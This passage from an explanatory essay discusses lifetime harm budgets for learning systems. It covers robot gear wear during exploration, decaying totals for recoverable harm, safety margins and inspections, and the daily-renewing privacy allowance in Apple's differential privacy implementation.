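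The best choice of exploration method depends heavily on the estimate of gear life. In bench tests, real gearboxes lasted about 40 times as long as one prediction said they would. If all the gear lives in the table were 40 times longer, falls would be the only limit that mattered. PADA-2 alone would then be the best choice, at 169 minutes, and even ε-greedy exploration would last longer than PADA.

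### When to spend the budget

A lifetime budget limits the total without determining when to use it. Spending early has a clear advantage, because whatever the robot learns can reduce wear for the rest of its life. But the life it spends on learning is no longer available for work. Suppose three robots start with identical gears:

| Gear life spent on learning | Wear per hour afterwards | Working life |
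|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 45 hours |
| 30% | 0.5% | 140 hours |
| 50% | 0.4% | 125 hours |

The middle robot works longest. Its extra practice saved many times the gear life it used up. The last robot practiced further, which wore away more gear life than the added skill saved. Nobody knows these figures before learning starts, but a program can estimate them as it learns. It could stop exploring when the latest improvement in the wear rate saves less gear life than the practice needed to achieve it.

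A designer can limit the running total of damage with a ceiling that rises over time. For a learner that does most of its damage early, the ceiling might reach 60% of the budget in the first few hundred episodes and then rise slowly. The equal shares in Brantley and colleagues' method would not suit such a learner.

There are also reasons to save part of the budget for later. Heavy loads early in life tend to make metal fail sooner than Miner's rule predicts, so a robot may do better to learn gentle movements first and risk harder ones later. It may also learn more per unit of damage in later trials, since a robot that can already walk spends less of each trial falling over. The robot will also need to explore again when a part changes or it gets a new task.

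### Harm that recovers

Heat, and perhaps annoyance, fades with time. For such harm, a leaky total is more suitable than a permanent one:

w ← ρ·w + c

Here w is the current accumulated harm, to which the limit applies, c is the new harm at each step, and ρ is the share of accumulated harm that remains from one step to the next. If ρ = 1, no harm fades and w is a lifetime total, while if ρ = 0, all earlier harm fades at once and the limit on w is a per-step limit. No value of ρ gives a per-episode limit, because under that limit there is no recovery during an episode and complete recovery at the end.

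If c is constant, w levels off at c/(1 − ρ). Suppose a motor keeps 90% of its excess heat each minute and must stay within 50 °C of room temperature. It can work indefinitely at a rate that adds 5 °C a minute. Starting at room temperature, it can work at twice that rate for six minutes before it has to slow down. If it begins a new episode after only a minute's rest, the leaky total still includes most of the heat from the last one.

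This depends on getting ρ right. If the motor really keeps 95% of its heat, the rate that seemed safe heats it to 100 °C above room temperature. Some harms are also only partly reversible. A hot motor cools within the hour, but its insulation ages permanently, so the motor needs a leaky total for its temperature and a lifetime budget for its insulation.

Actions can also refill a budget. McMahan and Zhu treat refuelling as a negative cost, and *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) studies the bandit version of such budgets. Replacing a gear works the same way, but it restores only that gear's budget, and only the part already used. Replacing a gear with D = 0.3 gives back 0.3, which brings its remaining budget from 0.7 to 1.

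### Damage known only roughly

A program can only estimate fatigue, so the budget needs a safety margin. Suppose the real lives of a type of gear vary around the estimate, with about two thirds lasting between half and twice as long. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a designer who wants 99% of the gears to survive has to stop using them at about a fifth of the estimated life. If two thirds instead last between a tenth and ten times as long, the limit is below half a percent, which would leave almost no life for learning.

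Most gears would be far from failure at such a limit. Inspection can recover some of this unused life because it replaces part of the estimate with an observation. In the textbook example of a growing crack, the crack's half-length reached 0.28 mm after half of the load cycles. An inspector who can reliably find a crack of that size has the other half of the growth period to catch it. Inspections spaced a quarter of the period apart would give at least two chances.

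A robot could therefore start with a small budget and get an extension each time an inspection finds no damage. The extension must be shorter than the time an undetected crack takes to become dangerous. A clean inspection doesn't set D back to zero, since metal can lose much of its life before any crack is visible.

This doesn't help if the harm appears long after the exposure. A heart scan soon after treatment with doxorubicin may look normal years before the heart fails, so doctors can't safely extend the lifetime dose based on that scan alone.

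### Apple's daily privacy allowance

A budget that renews when the harm does not recover can look strict while limiting very little. Apple's early use of differential privacy is a well-documented example. Differential privacy adds random noise to people's data so that the statistics collected reveal little about any one person. Its privacy loss, written ε, measures how much taking part may raise a person's risk. The risk can grow by a factor of up to e^ε, which is 2.7 for a loss of 1 and almost nine million for a loss of 16. When someone contributes several items, the standard bound adds up the losses from each item.

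*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) examined the program Apple used to collect new words, emojis and other data from people who had opted in. Apple had not published the program's settings, so the researchers took the code apart and watched what it sent. The privacy loss was 1 or 2 for each item, which is within the usual range. But the program allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day for the four types of data that Apple had first announced, and this allowance was renewed daily. The permitted loss therefore reached 5,840 after a year and could keep growing without limit.

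Checking each item separately would have found nothing unusual. Even with the daily limit, the problem is apparent only when you consider how many days there will be. Information that has left a computer doesn't become private again overnight, so the harm gave no reason to reset the limit each day.

The total is an upper bound, and most people probably lost much less. They may not have used the full allowance, and Apple said it collected no identifiers, which should make it harder to link a person's data from one day to the next. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using the method at all. They recommended that it publish its settings, give users a choice, and set sensible limits for each day and for the device's lifetime.

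Per-episode allowances can stay within a lifetime limit B if they shrink fast enough. If episode k gets 0.6·B/k², the total stays below B however many episodes there are, so the designer doesn't need to know the number beforehand. The first episode gets 60% of the budget, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. This might suit a learner whose harm falls quickly towards zero, but it can't suit a walking robot, because every step wears the gears a little and they will eventually wear out under any schedule if the robot keeps walking.

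### Unknown limits, early stops and too little learning

The most basic objection to lifetime budgets is that often nobody knows B, as with a new drug or trust in an online service. If regular checks can detect harm in time, a low provisional budget combined with those checks is better than no limit. Otherwise, a precise-looking number may give false confidence. Total exposure is still worth recording, because without those records nobody can work out later what the limit should have been.

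A budget may also run out when it is unsafe to stop. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a moving car or a patient halfway through treatment needs a safe way to finish, and the program has to reserve part of the budget for that. McMahan and Zhu point out that knapsack methods let the learner keep the reward it earned before overspending, which gives it an incentive to take one last damaging action as the budget runs out. A program can avoid this by blocking any action that could exceed the budget.

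The hardest objection to answer is that a safe budget may allow too little exploration to learn anything. The lower bound for knapsack bandits shows that with a small enough budget, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Stopping early can also leave a robot with a half-learned policy that wears its gears faster than a finished one would. Sun and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem because they ended episodes at the first violation. They eased it by adding a component that helps the policy apply what it learns in one place to others, which makes better use of limited experience without adding to it.

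Brantley and colleagues accept that learning from scratch will sometimes break limits, and suggest starting from data collected in advance when the stakes are high. Collecting that data may also do harm, but the harm can be spread over many machines. A full run of PADA used 1.86 gears on average, too much for one Leo. If ten robots shared the same amount of practice and pooled their data, each would use about a fifth of a gear. The total wear would be no lower, and the robots would have to be similar enough to learn from one another's data, but none would be likely to break.
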